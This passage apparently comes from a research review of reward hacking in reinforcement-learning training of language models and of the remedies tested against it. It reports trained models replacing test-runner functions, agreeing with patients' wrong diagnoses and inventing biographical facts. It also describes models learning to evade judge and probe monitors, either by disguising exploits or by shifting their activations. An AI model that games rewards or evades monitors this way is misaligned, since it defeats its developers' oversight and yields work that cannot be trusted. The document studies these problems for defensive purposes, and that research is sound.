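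Some criteria reward useful information that the model has just found. Others penalize bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. For each question, the score is:

score = sum of (weight × judge's mark) / sum of the positive weights

The judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and criteria for bad habits have negative weights. An answer that fully meets two criteria worth 1 point each but also copies a web page (weight −1) scores (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

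To keep the rubric short, the program removes any added criterion on which every answer gets the same mark, then keeps those with the widest spread of marks. A possible weakness, which the study doesn't test, is that if copying spread to every answer to a question, the program would remove the criterion against it because all the answers would get the same mark. GRPO couldn't have used the criterion at that point anyway.

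Rubrics that changed during training raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points out of 100 compared with fixed rubrics, and the gap grew as training went on. Those benchmarks have their own rubrics, which people wrote or checked. The gain doesn't show how much exploitation the new criteria prevented, because they also rewarded new information. The method needs a capable model to rewrite rubrics throughout training, on top of a final run that took 27,000 GPU-hours. A version that used a small model, Qwen3 8B, to write the criteria and judge the answers still gained 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 for the version with GPT models.

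### Monitoring for exploitation during training

A monitor checks responses for exploitation during training, and the training program penalizes or discards those the monitor flags. Wong and colleagues tested this on three tasks with Qwen3 4B, which answered without writing out its reasoning first. They usually repeated each setup ten times.

| Task | Intended goal | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems and pass the tests | Replace the function that runs the tests |
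| Medical chat | Give advice consistent with a physician's answer | Agree with the patient's wrong diagnosis for half the reward |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed and well-written paragraph | Invent facts, because detail counts double |

The medical task comes closest to training on a biased LLM judge's scores, because its reward is designed to imitate a judge that gives higher scores for agreement.

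The researchers compared two kinds of monitor. One was an LLM judge, usually Qwen3 235B, which read each response and rated it from 0 to 10 for signs of exploitation. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained the probes on related behavior from other datasets, such as deception for the coding task. By default, a flagged response lost as much reward as a correct answer earned. In some other runs, the penalty grew with the monitor's score. In others, the researchers left flagged responses out of the update, which they call screening.

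#### How much exploitation remained

On the coding task, the default penalty failed with both monitors, and most runs still ended in exploitation. With Qwen3 235B as the monitor, the trained model solved 12.7% of the test problems, only slightly more than before training and far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. With GLM 5.1, a stronger monitor, it solved 19.4%, even though the two monitors had been about equally accurate beforehand.

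The rewards show why a fairly accurate monitor can fail. Working code earned 3 points, compiling earned another 0.5, and being flagged by the monitor subtracted 3. When exploitation began, the model was solving about 35% of problems. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average, more than the 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points for a successful exploit.

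Before training, however, Qwen3 235B caught only 67% of exploits and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other responses. By the same arithmetic, an exploit was then worth 1.48 points and an honest attempt 1.45, compared with 3.5 and 1.55 without the penalty. The penalty therefore removed almost all of the exploit's advantage, but an exploit was still worth slightly more than an honest attempt, even before the model learned to avoid the monitor.

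Models trained against a monitor learned to evade it. When the monitor was a judge, they made their exploits look more innocent. Models trained against a probe first favored exploits that it already missed, and later their internal activations changed so that the probe stopped flagging exploits. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors that made random mistakes, which a model can't learn to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

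#### Penalties, screening and easier problems

Stronger penalties suppressed more exploitation but also increased the incentive to avoid the monitor. In the harshest probe setup, which used a double penalty that grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into worthless answers that escaped the penalty.

Screening stopped models from changing their activations to avoid the probe, but it didn't stop exploitation. Even when the researchers used perfect labels to screen out every exploit, four of ten runs learned to exploit the tests. Some responses replaced the tests but also solved the problem. These didn't count as exploits, so training could still reinforce replacing tests.

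Easier problems also reduced exploitation. With no monitor, all runs on the hard set ended in exploitation. On the easy set, 60% did, and exploitation started about 70 steps later on average. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that hard problems favor worthless answers.

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues combined what they had learned by making the monitors flag more responses, replacing some hard problems with easier ones, and using either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. The table compares these improved versions with training without a monitor.

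| Task and monitor | Change in exploitation rate | Change in task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Medical chat, judge | −23.2 points | None |
| Biography, probe | −9 points | Total score fell from 1.46 to 1.36 |
| Biography, judge | −86.2 points | Total score fell from 1.46 to 1.25 |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced exploitation to the level of a model trained without the loophole. For biographies, the lower total is misleading because it also credits invented detail. A checker could confirm 11% of claims with no monitor, 32% with the improved judge, and 49% for a model trained without the loophole, so the monitor recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

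These are the most encouraging results for any remedy that acts during training, but the researchers already knew the exploits and used labelled examples to set the monitors' thresholds. A developer facing an unknown exploit couldn't do that.

### Limits on how far the component may move

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, where the judge may be more reliable. Ackermann and colleagues measured the penalty's benefits and drawbacks in their mathematics experiment. They also tested gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients instead of distance from the starting model. They reason that many exploits sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the output changes the reward a lot. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

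| Limit | Program as reward, 0.5B model | Program as reward, 1.5B model | Judge as reward, 0.5B model | Judge as reward, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty kept the larger model from collapsing when a judge supplied the reward. When a program supplied the reward, the penalty slowed learning, gave little protection, and lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points. Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every comparison, and in a related experiment it added only about 1% to the time per step. The larger model had only one run per setup, so its exact figures are uncertain.

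A KL penalty doesn't distinguish quality from bias. Under the rule given earlier for Alazraki and colleagues' method, a prompt's odds grow by a factor of exp(score gain/β). Suppose 8% of prompts include a request for headings before training, and that request raises the judge's score by 1.2 points through bias alone. Other things being equal, the share rises to about 22% when β is 1 and 91% when β is 0.25. A larger β would limit this increase, but it would also limit the spread of useful advice that raised the score by the same amount.

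The KL penalty works best on exploits that the starting model is unlikely to produce, such as strings of brackets. Wong and colleagues used a weak KL penalty in all their runs, and the models still learned to exploit the reward. When Goel and colleagues removed the penalty in a test with a small research planner, the plans scored higher with a held-out judge.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of gradient regularization, which is that it may favor a wrong answer on a broad plateau of reward. A judge's preference for headings could create such a plateau, because dozens of differently worded requests for headings would raise the score by the same amount.

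When a developer optimizes a prompt instead of weights, the equivalent limit is an instruction to change the prompt as little as possible. In PrefPO, this instruction slightly reduced prompt hacking but also lowered the pass rate.

### What a frozen model would change

The table lists where researchers have tested each remedy and how a frozen downstream model might affect it. The last column is inference, since none of these studies compared a remedy with and without a frozen model.

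| Remedy | Tested on | Probable effect of a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased judge | Fixed inputs | Little change for style biases, because the frozen model follows ordinary style requests |
| Panel of judges | *TAPR*'s prompt rewriter, without a gold measure | Less benefit, because the exploits that remain are more likely to be ones that judges share |
| Fixed rules | LinkedIn's query writer and profile summarizer | Rules for prompts are easier to evade by rewording than rules for answers |
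| Known answers or execution | Prompt rewriters and planners | Still strong, but the component may supply the answer itself |
| Changing rubrics | A model that searches and answers | The model that revises the rubric should read the prompts as well as the answers |
| Monitors | Models that answer directly | Slower evasion if the monitor reads the answers, because the component controls them only indirectly |
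| KL penalty | Models that answer directly, a research planner and, at low strength, Alazraki and colleagues' prompt rewriter | Less protection, because a small change in the prompt can change every answer |
| Gradient regularization | Models that answer directly | Uncertain, because style requests may not form sharp peaks |
| Minimal edits | Optimized prompts | A short edit can still have a large effect |

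These remedies work best against exploits such as stray brackets, most of which a frozen model already blocks. The ordinary requests that get through are harder to describe in a rule and harder for a monitor to flag. The large gain from a KL penalty in the mathematics experiment is therefore unlikely to recur with a prompt rewriter, because its answers would rarely have collapsed without the penalty.

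In a pipeline, unlike in a single model, developers can also have a monitor read the prompts while the judge scores only the answers. To exploit the judge without being caught by the monitor, a component would need a prompt that looks harmless and still leads to an answer the judge overrates. A request for headings does both, so against that kind of exploit developers still need a judge that doesn't reward headings or a measure of whether headings help.
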